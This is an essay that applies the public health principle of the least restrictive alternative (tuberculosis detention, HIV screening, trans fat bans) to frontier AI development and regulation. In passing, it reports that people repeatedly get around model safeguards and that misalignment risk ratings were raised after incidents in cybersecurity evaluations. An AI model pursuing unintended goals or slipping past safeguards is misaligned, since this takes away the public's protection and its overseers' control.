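# The least restrictive alternative in public health ethics and law, and whether it can govern AI risk

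## What the least restrictive alternative is and why it might apply to AI

The least restrictive alternative is a rule in public health ethics and law. When several measures would achieve a goal about equally well, the rule requires a government to choose the one that restricts liberty least. It is one part of a broader test for measures that infringe people's rights, meaning that they act against those rights, whether or not there is good reason to. Health officials face this test whenever they consider quarantine, compulsory treatment or mandatory screening.

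Tuberculosis patients, for example, have to take drugs for months, and those who stop early may fall ill again, infect other people and help drug-resistant strains emerge. A health department can encourage patients to finish by giving them money, food or free transport, or it can lock them in a hospital until they recover.

The department has to meet three conditions to justify the locked ward. Detention has to be effective, meaning that it will probably achieve its stated goal. A week in hospital does little if the patient goes home uncured and stops taking the drugs again. Detention also has to be proportionate, meaning that its probable benefits outweigh what it infringes, and taking away half a year of someone's freedom is a serious infringement. Finally, it has to be necessary, meaning that no less infringing option would achieve the goal equally well. If a bus pass would keep the same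 patient in treatment, detention is unnecessary even if it works perfectly.

American health departments have used measures ranging from free food to detention to get tuberculosis patients to finish treatment. The CDC's *Approaches to Improving Adherence to Antituberculosis Therapy* covers South Carolina and New York City between 1986 and 1991. South Carolina routinely offered food, clothing, books and free rides to the clinic, at a cost of $0.95 to $20 per treatment. If patients still missed doses, a health worker watched them swallow each one, which cost $653 per patient. Twenty-seven people missed even those appointments, and the state obtained court orders against them. Twenty-three of them then finished treatment. The other four, out of 3,465 patients in total, were sent to a locked facility for an average of 68 days, at about $10,700 each. Cash and goods seem to help in poorer countries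 too. *Factors Contributing to Pulmonary TB Treatment Lost to Follow-Up in Developing Countries* cites earlier studies in which they improved treatment outcomes.

New York had worse results with confinement. Between 1988 and April 1991 the city committed 33 patients to hospital, at about $66,000 each. Nine months later, ten were cured or still taking their medicine, eight were back in hospital, four had died, and the city had lost track of the other eleven. These results aren't fairly comparable with South Carolina's, because New York committed only people who had repeatedly abandoned treatment, and about a quarter of the city's tuberculosis patients were homeless. Longer stays seem to have helped. Eight of the 13 patients the city held for more than 62 days did well, compared with two of the 20 it held for less time.

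Longer detention worked better. Eden and Frieden, in *Detention until cure as a last resort*, followed 46 patients in a locked New York unit in 1993 and 1994. The median stay was 186 days, and 37 of the 46 completed treatment. Detention can therefore be effective. The best evidence on whether it is necessary comes from *The use of legal action in New York City to ensure treatment* (Gasner, Maw and colleagues, 1999), which reviewed the records of more than 8,000 patients. The city issued legal orders against fewer than 4 percent of them. It ordered 139 people into detention and 150 to take their medication under observation, and the observation orders often worked. Most patients with severe social problems, including most of those who were homeless or used crack cocaine, needed no order. A health department that detained everyone in those groups would have locked up many people unnecessarily.

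Detaining patients in a locked ward also raises moral concerns besides liberty. All 46 patients in Eden and Frieden's study belonged to minority groups, and 70 percent had been homeless at some point. Gasner and colleagues concluded that the city had chosen whom to detain based on their tuberculosis history, not their social characteristics, but a policy can burden poor people most even if no one intends it to. Many ethicists therefore prefer a broader rule, least infringement, which covers every moral consideration a measure infringes, including privacy, fairness and trust.

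### From Mill to the frameworks of 2002

The reasoning behind the least restrictive alternative is older than the term. In 1859 the English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* that society may use force against a person only to prevent harm to others, a rule later writers call the harm principle. Mill held that harm to others can justify interference but does not always do so.

Mill's discussion of poisons is a search for the least restrictive alternative, though he didn't call it that. If people bought poison only to commit murder, the state could ban it. But people also buy it for useful purposes, which a ban would prevent, so Mill considered milder options. A warning label would not restrict buyers, who could hardly object to knowing that the product was dangerous. Requiring a medical certificate would make the drug always expensive and sometimes impossible to get for legitimate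 uses. He preferred a register in which the seller would record the time of the sale, the buyer's name and address, the quantity and the stated purpose. This would barely inconvenience honest buyers but would make it much harder for a poisoner to escape detection.

A century later, US judges were making the same kind of comparison. A 1958 Arkansas statute required every teacher in a state-supported school or college to file a yearly list of every organization they had belonged to or regularly supported in the previous five years. B. T. Shelton, who had taught in Little Rock for 25 years and belonged to the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People, refused to file the list, and the school district did not renew his contract. In *Shelton v. Tucker* (1960), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that Arkansas had a legitimate interest in whether its teachers were fit to teach. But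 it struck the statute down for going far beyond that interest by making teachers disclose even their ties to churches, political parties and social clubs. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that a court must judge such a law in the light of "less drastic means for achieving the same basic purpose."

Lawyers came to call this the least restrictive means test, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's article on *Shelton v. Tucker*. The test was limited from the start, with the Supreme Court observing in a footnote that officials had more leeway in areas that raised different constitutional issues. The strict version of the rule developed around freedoms such as speech and association, and it did not automatically apply to everything a government might regulate.

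A federal appeals court then applied the rule to civil commitment, the compulsory hospital confinement of people with mental illness. Police had found Catherine Lake, aged sixty, wandering around Washington in 1962, and a court committed her to Saint Elizabeths, a mental hospital. She had a senile brain disease and a poor memory. A psychiatrist testified that she was no danger to others and could acceptably live in a nursing home with some supervision. In the D.C. Circuit's *Lake v. Cameron* (1966), Chief Judge David Bazelon wrote for a five-to-four majority that confinement for a person's own protection should go no further than protection requires. The government had to look for alternatives, because Lake had no way of knowing what existed. Bazelon suggested options such as an identity card, visiting nurses, day care and foster care. Judge Warren Burger, dissenting, thought that it was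 not the courts' role to survey social services, and that it would be foolish to put a confused woman back on the streets with an identity tag.

After the appeals court's ruling, the case went back to the trial judge, who heard from the hospital and the city's health and welfare officials. In *Lake v. Cameron* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 1967), he found that Lake needed supervision around the clock, that public funds would not cover a private nursing home, and that only Saint Elizabeths could take her, so she stayed there. The appeals court had made the government search for an alternative, but the search could not get Lake into a nursing home without money to pay for it.

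Public health ethicists set out the test systematically in the early 2000s. In *Public Health Ethics*, Childress, Faden and colleagues (2002) proposed five conditions for justifying health measures that override other moral claims. They noted that some of these conditions closely resemble strict scrutiny, the review that US courts apply when a law burdens a fundamental liberty. They too used tuberculosis as an example, arguing that officials should prefer incentives to forcible detention, other things being equal, and that anyone who favors detention must give supportable reasons for thinking it necessary. They added that in many contexts officials need not try the gentler option before using the more restrictive one.

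The same year, the Canadian physician Ross Upshur published a shorter framework that was stricter on this point. *Principles for the Justification of Public Health Intervention* (2016), a summary from the Canadian public health policy centre NCCHPP, quotes his rule that officials should use more coercive methods only when less coercive ones have failed. Similarly, in American tuberculosis policy, the CDC reserved commitment for patients who were still not taking treatment after a range of less restrictive options and who posed a substantial risk to their community.

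### The question for AI

Developers and governments defend frontier AI (the most capable general models at a given time) mainly by its expected benefits, which include new medicines, faster science, and economic growth. Many researchers believe these systems also carry a catastrophic risk, meaning a chance of mass death, lasting loss of human control, or extinction. Almost none of the people who would bear that risk have agreed to it.

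Consent is important in the tradition that runs from Mill to public health ethics. Childress and colleagues read Mill as saying that a person's conduct concerns other people when it harms them without their "free, voluntary, and undeceived consent and participation." Society may then intervene, coercively if necessary, to prevent serious risks to others. If the researchers are right about the risk, building frontier AI seems to be conduct of this kind.

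Both camps can cite evidence. AI models already write software and help with scientific research, but people have repeatedly found ways around the safeguards developers build into them.

The reasoning that protects a tuberculosis patient from being confined to a locked ward unnecessarily might also protect the public from unnecessary AI risks. If slower development, stronger safeguards or more specialized systems could deliver most of the benefits of frontier AI with much less danger, a rule of necessity would seem to favor them. A developer could also use the rule to object that a proposed law restricts its work more than safety requires. Ethicists and lawyers have published little that applies the test to AI in either direction, so the comparison has to start from the health cases and how AI differs from them.

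### How AI differs from an epidemic

Most of the actors in AI are private, whereas public health relies heavily on government power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Health Ethics* treats that reliance as one of the two features that set the field apart from the ethics of medical practice. When a health department detains a patient, the state is coercing a citizen and owes that citizen a justification. An AI company builds and sells a product without coercing anyone, and the risk to outsiders is a by-product of its business. Mill regarded trade as a social act that society may regulate, and his concern about limits on the sale of poisons was for the buyer's liberty, not the seller's. It is unclear how far a test for governments can bind or protect a company.

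Frontier AI could harm people in every country, most of whom have no vote where the developers work and no court in which to object. A detention order, by contrast, names one person, who can challenge it in court, as Catherine Lake did. Because the risk from AI is spread so widely, it is also harder to say when imposing it is wrong. Some libertarians defend compulsory vaccination by arguing that an unvaccinated child puts others at risk. Critics reply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, that private swimming pools and large cars do too. Some threshold has to separate the ordinary risks of living among other people from those that need special justification, and researchers disagree widely about how large the risk from AI is.

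Harm from AI may be irreversible. South Carolina could begin with bus fares and move up to court orders because a failure at one step left time for the next. Upshur's rule that coercion must wait until gentler methods have failed depends on people surviving the failure and learning from it. They could not do that after an extinction, and perhaps not after a lasting loss of control over AI. The version from Childress and colleagues fits better because it accepts good reasons to expect gentler methods to fail, without requiring a failed trial, but people would still have to argue about those forecasts.

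AI is already useful, but the benefits that would weigh most heavily against a catastrophe, such as cures for the major diseases, are still mostly predictions. That makes proportionality hard to judge. With tuberculosis, by contrast, doctors know what the drugs do, and New York could count the patients who finished their treatment. Necessity is also hard to judge, because it is difficult to say whether a safer system would be equally effective at something no system has yet done. And the safer alternative may go unbuilt, for the same reason that Lake never got her nursing home, if investors put most of their money into general models.

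Finally, rivals may go ahead anyway. Public health has a mild version of this problem, since infections cross borders and one country's precautions can be futile if its neighbors take none. In AI, the other parties are also competitors, so a company or country that holds back may give up the benefits and its lead without reducing the danger. Its restraint would then fail the condition of effectiveness, and every developer in the race can make this argument about the others.

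## The five conditions for justifying a public health measure

Public health aims to produce benefits, prevent harm and do the most good overall. Childress and colleagues wrote their five conditions for cases where those aims conflict with other moral claims, such as liberty, privacy, fairness, honesty and keeping promises. They rejected any fixed ranking, arguing that a rule that always put health above privacy, or liberty above health, would be implausible. Each claim counts unless something weightier overrides it in a particular case, and the conditions are a way of deciding whether something does.

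The first three conditions, which a locked tuberculosis ward has to meet, are effectiveness, proportionality and necessity. Proportionality covers a measure's side effects as well as the claims it infringes. Some of the authors thought "necessity" was too strong a word, but the group kept it to rule out a purely utilitarian approach, under which any measure would pass if it worked and did more good than harm.

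The least infringement condition applies even to a measure that is effective, proportionate and necessary. If the measure limits freedom, officials should choose the least restrictive version, and if it invades privacy, the least intrusive one. If they have to reveal confidential information, they should reveal only what is needed, and only to people who need it.

Public justification requires officials to explain an infringement to the people it affects whenever possible, and to give reasons those people could in principle accept. Childress and colleagues thought that this openness treats citizens as equals, and that the public cannot trust officials or hold them to account without it.

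### How HIV screening passes or fails

A screening program can cover everyone or a selected group, and it can be voluntary or mandatory. Childress and colleagues used HIV to show how the conditions apply to these options. Selective testing is generally preferable to universal testing, and voluntary to mandatory, as long as the milder program would achieve the goal. Screening the whole population for HIV does not meet the conditions, even if it is voluntary. Mandatory testing of donated blood, organs, sperm and eggs easily meets them. Mandatory testing of people may also meet them where those people could expose others to bodily fluids and the others cannot protect themselves.

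Screening pregnant women for HIV was the most controversial case. Before doctors had an effective treatment, some people called for mandatory testing, especially in communities they considered high-risk. Childress and colleagues thought these proposals failed all five conditions. A woman who tested positive would have lost her privacy, and doctors would have had no drug to protect her baby. Then researchers found that the antiretroviral drug zidovudine (AZT) could reduce transmission from mother to child. The moral claims had not changed, but screening could now be effective, which made the case for some kind of program much stronger.

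People still disagreed about which kind of testing to use. Mandatory testing in high-risk communities would have been more efficient, while voluntary testing of all pregnant women would have been better for liberty, privacy and justice. The voluntary program would have covered more women but infringed less on these values, so the number of people a measure covers is a poor guide to how much it infringes. Testing only certain communities singles them out, and someone whose result leaked could lose a job or insurance. In many situations, the paper favors making testing a reasonable choice, by offering support and protecting confidentiality, over compelling it.

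### The dispute over trans fats

Necessity and least infringement seem similar, but a dispute over trans fats showed that ethicists were reading them differently. Researchers have linked these fats to heart disease, and by 2010 many American state and local governments had banned artificial trans fats from restaurant food. The bioethicist David Resnik objected to the bans in *Trans Fat Bans and Human Freedom* (2010), worrying that they would lead to excessive government control over food. He argued that governments should ban a food only when they have substantial scientific evidence and when education and labeling are likely to be ineffective. He thought the trans fat bans might well be effective, proportionate and publicly justified. But they might fail on necessity and least infringement, because education and mandatory labeling together could work equally well, though he accepted that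 nobody yet knew whether they would.

James Wilson and Angus Dawson replied that Resnik had counted only the loss of freedom. They argued that people would very probably die while officials waited to see whether labels worked, and that he had given no reason to think those deaths mattered less than the infringement of liberty. They took necessity to mean that no other policy has a better balance of moral benefits over moral costs. They thought the least restrictive alternative was either a tie-breaker among equally good policies, and so almost superfluous, or a way of counting liberty twice.

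Allen and Selgelid (2017), in *Necessity and least infringement conditions in public health ethics*, found mistakes on both sides. Resnik had replaced least infringement, which covers every moral claim, with a rule about freedom alone. Wilson and Dawson were right to object to that, but they had turned necessity into a general weighing of benefits and burdens. The necessity condition, as Childress and colleagues wrote it, compares only equally effective measures. Allen and Selgelid class deaths from waiting as foregone benefits, the good that officials give up by choosing a less effective measure or none. Such deaths matter, but choosing between equally effective measures does not cause any, so they fall outside the necessity condition.

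They also rejected the charge that the conditions double count liberty. A plant needs enough water, but not too much. Water appears in both requirements without getting extra weight, and liberty can appear in several conditions in the same way.

A ban was therefore necessary only if labels would not work as well. A later modeling study of England, *Potential of trans fats policies to reduce socioeconomic inequalities in mortality*, suggests that labels would be less effective than a complete ban. Banning industrial trans fats from all processed food could halve the amount in the English diet. Better labeling and voluntary changes by manufacturers would together be at best half as effective, and the poorest fifth of the population might benefit little. But the American bans covered only restaurants. On one assumption about who eats out, a restaurant ban would have about 40 percent of a full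 ban's effect for the richest fifth and about 20 percent for the poorest. Labels might match that, so the study answers Resnik's objection to a total ban but not to a restaurant ban.

### One condition, with limits

Allen and Selgelid mainly claim that necessity and least infringement, as written, are logically equivalent. A measure is necessary if no equally effective alternative infringes less, which is the same as being the least infringing of the equally effective options. They also considered whether "necessary" could mean the only possible way to reach a goal. That reading would be far too strict, since officials can reach most health goals in several ways, and none of those ways would count as necessary.

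Childress and colleagues hinted at another way to distinguish necessity from least infringement when they wrote that a coercive measure must be "necessary in degree as well as in kind." Perhaps necessity determines the kind of measure, such as a tax instead of a ban, and least infringement determines its degree. Allen and Selgelid tested this idea with sugary drinks. A tax of 1,000,000 percent would raise the price of a drink to about $30,000, which is effectively a ban, so a difference in degree can become a difference in kind.

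Their other example is a 20 percent tax on large sugary drinks that applies only in the poorest areas, on the assumption that obesity is more common there. Suppose this tax would prevent as much obesity as a nationwide ban on the same drinks. Taxes are usually milder than bans, but this one burdens only the people who are worst off, while the ban treats everyone alike, so the ban is arguably less infringing. Officials therefore have to compare all the moral drawbacks of each measure and cannot rely on what type of measure it is.

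Even as a single condition, the rule applies only when the options are equally effective. Allen and Selgelid imagine an education campaign that produces 10 units of benefit at a cost of 1, and a quarantine that produces 20 at a cost of 10. Education gives far more benefit per unit of cost, but quarantine gives twice the total benefit and a slightly higher net benefit (10 versus 9). Because the two are not equally effective, the necessity condition cannot be used to choose between them.

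The rule also applies only when officials are choosing one measure for one specific goal. Quarantine slows the spread of a disease, and medicine helps people who already have it. If officials could use only the least infringing way of fighting an outbreak, they would have to give up either quarantine or medicine, even if using both would save more people.

Officials often don't know whether two measures are equally effective, and Allen and Selgelid doubt that either side should automatically bear the burden of proof. They suggest judging how well a measure meets each condition, instead of whether it passes or fails. A strong result on one condition could then make up for a weak one on another.

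### Training a more capable model

Neither paper discusses AI, but a developer deciding whether to train a more capable model could apply the same conditions. Whether the necessity condition rules anything out depends largely on how the developer states its goal. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, OpenAI argued that AI is already speeding up scientific discovery, helping to find treatments for diseases and strengthening national security, and that it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI." If the goal is smarter AI, training a smarter model is the only way to reach it, so the condition rules nothing out. Other methods might also achieve a more specific goal, such as treating a particular disease, so the developer would have alternatives to compare.

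To be effective, the new model would have to make that treatment more likely than existing models do, though how much evidence a developer needs for such a forecast is a separate problem. To be proportionate, its benefits would have to outweigh the risk it imposes on people without their consent. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risk, similarly requires it to explain, in a Risk Report published every three to six months, whether it believes the benefits justify the risks.

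Anthropic may, however, defend going ahead partly by arguing that its own systems add relatively little to the risks that other developers' systems pose anyway, which it calls marginal risk analysis. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* similarly allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to acknowledge any such change publicly and to check that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

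Every developer's marginal argument can be true while the public remains badly exposed. Suppose that ten developers together create a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, and that if any one stopped, the chance would fall only to 9.5 percent. Each could accurately say that it adds half a percentage point, but the public would still face the full 10 percent. Anthropic has promised to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve any report in which a marginal argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead.

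The necessity condition applies to the decision to train the model at all. The developer would have to show that it could not get the same benefit from existing models, from waiting until safeguards improve, or from narrow AI built for the task. Anthropic requires a Risk Report to cover the threats, evidence, safeguards and risk-benefit determination, but not to compare the model with safer ways of getting the same benefits. The closest requirement is an account of the benefits of keeping existing models or advancing further. Anthropic requires this account only when it judges the industry-wide risk to be high and relies partly on a marginal argument.

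Companies do much more to reduce the risk of a model they have already decided to build. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists isolated research environments, close monitoring of models used inside the company, and protections against misuse after release. Anthropic (2026) released one model in two configurations, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, and added safeguards to Fable 5, the version for general use. Least infringement requires these steps once a developer has good reason to train a model, but the steps themselves aren't that reason. If necessity and least infringement are the same condition, a developer must also compare its safest release plan with not training the model.

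The framework has no rule for cases in which the riskier option is also more effective, which is how developers will often describe their choice. If a more capable model would find treatments faster than a safer one, the two are not equally effective, so the necessity condition does not apply and the choice depends on proportionality alone. Childress and colleagues thought that people could weigh moral claims only in context, so they gave no weights for comparing possible cures with a possible catastrophe. Treating each condition as a matter of degree would help with uncertainty, but it would also let a large enough promised benefit make up for an unnecessary risk, which is close to the utilitarian reasoning they wanted the necessity condition to block.

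A general model also serves many goals at once, so a developer could object that nothing else does everything its model does. But Allen and Selgelid's argument about quarantine and medicine allows several measures to work together, so it is fairer to compare the general model with a set of safer tools, each serving one of the goals.

Another gap is that Childress and colleagues wrote mainly for public agencies. They observed that private groups often have more freedom in health work because they don't have to justify themselves to the political public, though they must still respect autonomy and disclose conflicts of interest. That freedom makes sense for a charity that runs free clinics and imposes little on anyone. But a company that exposes the whole public to a catastrophic risk, and profits from doing so, seems to owe at least as much justification as a health department does.

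### Public justification by AI companies

AI companies publish a great deal about risk. Their safety frameworks set out how they will respond as models become more dangerous, and their system cards describe the abilities, tests and safeguards of individual models. The law requires some of this disclosure, and in May 2026 OpenAI published a governance framework explaining how its practices fit legal requirements in California and the European Union. Companies also disclose more than they have to. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who had been skeptical of Anthropic's Risk Reports, wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August 2026 edition contained a lot of new information the company was not obliged to reveal, some of it alarming.

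According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary by an outside reader, Anthropic raised its rating for two of four threats, though neither went above "low." It also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its filters against chemical and biological weapons. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic explained that it had raised one of the ratings, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend), from very low to low because recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain.

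OpenAI also disclosed a dangerous ability in *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026. It said that its Astra model, given suitable tools and access, could find previously unknown security flaws and work out how to attack them, even in many well-defended systems and without a person directing each step. It also said the model needed stronger safeguards. Readers of these explanations learn what the danger is and why the company's view of it has changed, which is a substantial part of what public justification requires.

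Readers have trouble checking such explanations. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research group on AI governance, welcomed the Risk Reports but noted that they still rely largely on self-reporting. Mowshowitz's favorable view of the August report likewise depended on Anthropic "not silently omitting the worst of it." Anthropic itself is uncertain about some of the underlying judgments. In February, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it had become harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and that doing so took assessments "more subjective than we would like."

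The length of these documents is a further obstacle. The August report is 186 pages long and the system card for Fable 5 is 319. A reviewer who reads these documents regularly decided to skip parts of the system card in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Most people would read only the executive summary, where Anthropic at first gave the alignment risk as "low" although its detailed assessment was "very low." Anthropic later corrected the error.

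Anthropic may also redact its Risk Reports to protect trade secrets or for legal, safety or privacy reasons. It promises to disclose that each redaction exists and aims to justify it briefly. In the first report under the current policy, from February 2026, Anthropic redacted an entire appendix, including the title. Childress and colleagues accepted that officials may, in rare cases, temporarily withhold information. Their examples, which did not include a company's commercial interest, were national security, unreliable health data, and disclosures that could themselves cause harm, such as reports of suicide clusters.

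Independent reviewers could make the public less dependent on the companies' word. Anthropic requires an outside review when a report covers a model able to automate AI research and the public version omits information important for judging the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review in other cases. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a broader arrangement in which four outside organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, examine OpenAI's models, safeguards and monitoring. The protocols cover conflicts of interest and publication. These reviews help establish whether a company has described the risk accurately, but people may still have good reason to reject its case for imposing that risk.

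One of OpenAI's arguments for building smarter AI is that it strengthens national security. Americans might accept that as a reason to bear some risk, but a farmer in Kenya, who faces the same risk of extinction, has much less reason to. Better treatments for disease are a more promising justification, but only if they are likely to reach her. Even if she accepts that one company's restraint would achieve nothing while its rivals continue, the companies together could reduce the danger, and she could reasonably ask why they haven't agreed to do so.

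Broken commitments also make a company's reasons harder to accept. Childress and colleagues counted promise-keeping among the moral claims a health measure could infringe, and they regarded trust as essential. Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. In February 2026 it dropped that commitment, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. GovAI thought it better to be honest about such constraints than to keep commitments the company would not follow in practice, but worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Anthropic has published nine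 versions of the policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026. It records the changes openly, but outsiders can hardly rely on any one version for long.

Childress and colleagues also wanted officials to consult affected people before adopting a policy. They drew on the philosopher Norman Daniels, who argued that a fair process needs public reasons, evidence that fair-minded people would consider relevant, and a way to appeal and revise decisions. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. This requirement would make a company set out its reasons while it could still stop, but would not give the public a say.

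Under Anthropic's policy, experts inside the company draft the Risk Report, colleagues criticize it, and trusted outsiders usually comment. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then make the final decision, which the board and trust must also approve when a marginal argument is central to it. The policy does not require them to consult the wider public. Someone who rejects an AI company's reasons can stop using its products but will still be exposed to the risk.

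## Whether the test limits AI regulation or AI development

Someone who rejects an AI company's reasons might ask the government to restrict the company. The company could then cite the same conditions to argue that the restriction is harsher than safety requires. Both would be applying the least restrictive alternative test correctly, but they would disagree about the goal and about what counts as the infringement.

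When the test limits regulation, the goal is to reduce the risk from AI, and the infringement is the liberty that developers and users lose. A government therefore has to choose the mildest rule that makes AI safe enough. When the test limits development, the goal is to obtain AI's benefits, and the infringement is the risk that developers impose on everyone else. A developer then has to choose the least dangerous way to get those benefits.

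Suppose a government is considering the four policies below, for which the numbers are invented. Risk is the chance of a catastrophe over the next 20 years. Benefit is the share of AI's possible benefits that people would receive if no catastrophe happened. Restriction is a score for lost liberty, from 0 to 10.

| Policy | Risk | Benefit | Restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new rules | 10% | 100% | 0 |
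| Mandatory testing before release | 4% | 95% | 2 |
| Limit on how capable models may be | 1% | 85% | 5 |
| Pause on frontier development | 0.5% | 30% | 9 |

To apply the test to regulation, the government sets a safety target, say a risk of at most 5 percent. Testing, the capability limit and the pause all meet it. Testing restricts liberty least of the three, so the government should choose it. To apply the test to development, the government instead sets a target for benefits, say at least 80 percent. The pause misses this target, but the other three policies meet it. The capability limit imposes the least risk of those three, so the government should choose it.

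The least restrictive alternative test has been used to support opposite advice about limiting AI capability. A developer can argue that a limit is unnecessary because testing would make AI safe enough. Members of the public can use the same test to argue that models above the limit are unnecessary, since people could get enough of AI's benefits without those models.

The government's targets determine which policy each version of the test favors. If the government accepts a risk of only 1 percent, testing no longer qualifies, and the test applied to regulation favors the capability limit. If it wants at least 90 percent of the benefits, the capability limit no longer qualifies, and the test applied to development favors testing. With both targets changed, each version favors the policy that the other favored before, although the policies themselves are the same. Someone who wants light regulation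 should therefore care at least as much about the safety target as about which version of the test the government uses.

Targets also simplify the rule, because every policy that meets them counts as equally effective. On Allen and Selgelid's stricter reading, testing is less effective than the capability limit because it leaves four times as much risk, so the government would have to decide whether the limit's extra safety is worth the lost benefits and liberty.

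### Is imposing a risk an infringement?

Few people deny that a government needs a justification for restricting someone's freedom. Applying the test to AI development depends on a more disputed premise, that exposing people to a risk of harm infringes their rights even if the harm never happens. If only actual harm counted, a reckless developer would infringe no one's rights unless its models caused a catastrophe, and there might then be no survivors to bring a complaint.

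If a man points a revolver with one bullet in it at a sleeping stranger, spins the cylinder and pulls the trigger, most people would say that he wronged the stranger, even if the gun doesn't fire and the stranger never finds out. In that case there was no harm, so the wrong must be something else. In *Rights, Explanation, and Risks* (1997), the philosopher David McCarthy argued that people have a general right that others not impose risks of harm on them.

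It is harder to say what the stranger has lost. In his 2017 book *Imposing Risk*, the legal philosopher John Oberdiek argues that imposing a risk on people reduces their autonomy by taking away safe options. If someone sets a trap on one of two paths through a wood, walkers have one fewer safe path, even if they all take the other. On this view the risk from frontier AI is an especially clear case, since nobody could escape an extinction by moving elsewhere. But a walker who never meant to take the trapped path, and never hears of the trap, seems to have lost very little. Oberdiek's account fits the revolver less well than it fits AI, because the sleeping stranger wasn't choosing between options.

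The best-known objection is that a right against risk would forbid driving. Every driver exposes pedestrians to a small chance of death without their consent, and people who cook with gas impose a similar risk on their neighbors. If imposing such risks infringes rights, hardly anyone could get through a day without infringing someone's rights.

Judith Jarvis Thomson gave one answer in *Some Ruminations on Rights* (1977), where she used "violate" only for infringing a right wrongly. On her usage, drivers can infringe the pedestrians' right without violating it if they have a good enough reason for the trip.

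This answer permits driving only when the driver has a justification, and necessity is a demanding justification. A commuter who could just as easily take the train would have to take it, which most people would find absurd for such a small risk. A defender of the right could say that risks below some threshold need no justification, but would then have to say where the threshold is. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick doubted that a theory of natural rights could set such a threshold in a principled way.

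A risk threshold is even harder to set for AI. Suppose a technology exposes each of eight billion people to a one-in-a-million chance of death. If the deaths are independent, about 8,000 people will probably die. If the technology kills either everyone or no one, there is a one-in-a-million chance of extinction. Each person's risk is the same in both cases, so both would fall on the same side of a threshold for individual risk, although many people would consider the chance of extinction far worse. A threshold for AI would have to be based on total harm as well as individual risk.

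The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson answered the driving objection without using a threshold. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), he began with a right not to be exposed to risk by other people, but accepted that social life would be impossible if nothing could override it. He proposed that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only if the exposure is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Driving can meet this standard because pedestrians are often drivers or passengers themselves, trucks bring them their food, and traffic laws restrain everyone on the road.

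Frontier AI is much less reciprocal. A few companies create the risk, and almost none of the people exposed to it could impose a comparable risk in return. The system might still work to everyone's advantage if its benefits were large, but they would have to reach everyone, including the farmer in Kenya. She might be better off with frontier AI than with no AI, but worse off than with a safer kind of AI that would give her the same medicines. Whether the system meets Hansson's criterion therefore depends on the comparison, and comparing frontier AI with a safer way to get the same benefits is the necessity test.

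Another objection is that researchers disagree widely about the odds of an AI catastrophe, whereas people agree on the odds with a revolver. If the models turn out to have been incapable of causing a catastrophe, it is unclear whether their developers imposed a risk on anyone. The natural reply is that risk depends on the evidence available when people act. A man who fires a gun he has good reason to think is loaded takes a risk with someone's life, even if the chamber was empty. This reply is weaker when experts interpret the same evidence differently.

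Regulation can also lead to deaths. If a pause delays a cure by ten years, people will die of the disease in the meantime, and their families might say that the government imposed that risk on them. The usual response, that the disease kills these patients and the government only fails to save them, is less convincing when the government has forbidden someone else to develop the cure. The test applied to development does count these deaths as lost benefits, but it would be wrong to describe a pause as free of risk.

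The driving objection shows that a right against having risk imposed on you can't be absolute, but it doesn't refute the premise that large risks need a justification. Frontier AI poses a far greater risk than any commuter does if the researchers who take catastrophic risk seriously are even roughly right, but if they are badly wrong, the test gives much less reason to object to AI development.

### Right-to-compute laws

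Some legislators have written the test into bills on computing, as a limit on regulation. Montana was the first state to pass one. Under the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), state and local governments may restrict the ownership or lawful use of computational resources only where this is "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest." Computational resources include hardware, software, algorithms and machine learning. The act counts an interest as compelling only if it is vital to public protection and "cannot be achieved through less restrictive means," so the least restrictive alternative is part of the definition.

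The legislature based this right on the Montana constitution's protections for property and free expression. Schmauch's *Groundbreaking ‘Right to Compute’ legislation signed into law* reports the Montana Senate Republicans' explanation that "computation is speech." If so, restrictions on AI should face the kind of strict review the Supreme Court applied to Arkansas's rule for teachers in *Shelton v. Tucker*. The argument is fairly plausible for someone who uses a chatbot to write a pamphlet. It is weaker for a company training a model that can break into computer networks, because people object to what the model could do, regardless of what it expresses.

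The compelling interests listed in Montana's act include stopping fraud, protecting people from harmful deepfakes and preventing nuisances from data centers. Catastrophic risk is not listed, but the list is not exhaustive, and preventing mass death would presumably qualify. The state could still regulate frontier AI if it could show that nothing less restrictive would work. The act does not override federal law, and a later legislature could amend or repeal it.

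The act also has a safety rule, which requires anyone who uses a critical AI system to control critical infrastructure to write a reasonable risk management policy after deploying it. The original bill required shutdown capabilities, but legislators replaced that requirement with the policy. A written policy burdens operators less, but it would satisfy the necessity condition only if it protected the public about as well as an off switch, which seems doubtful once a system is already malfunctioning.

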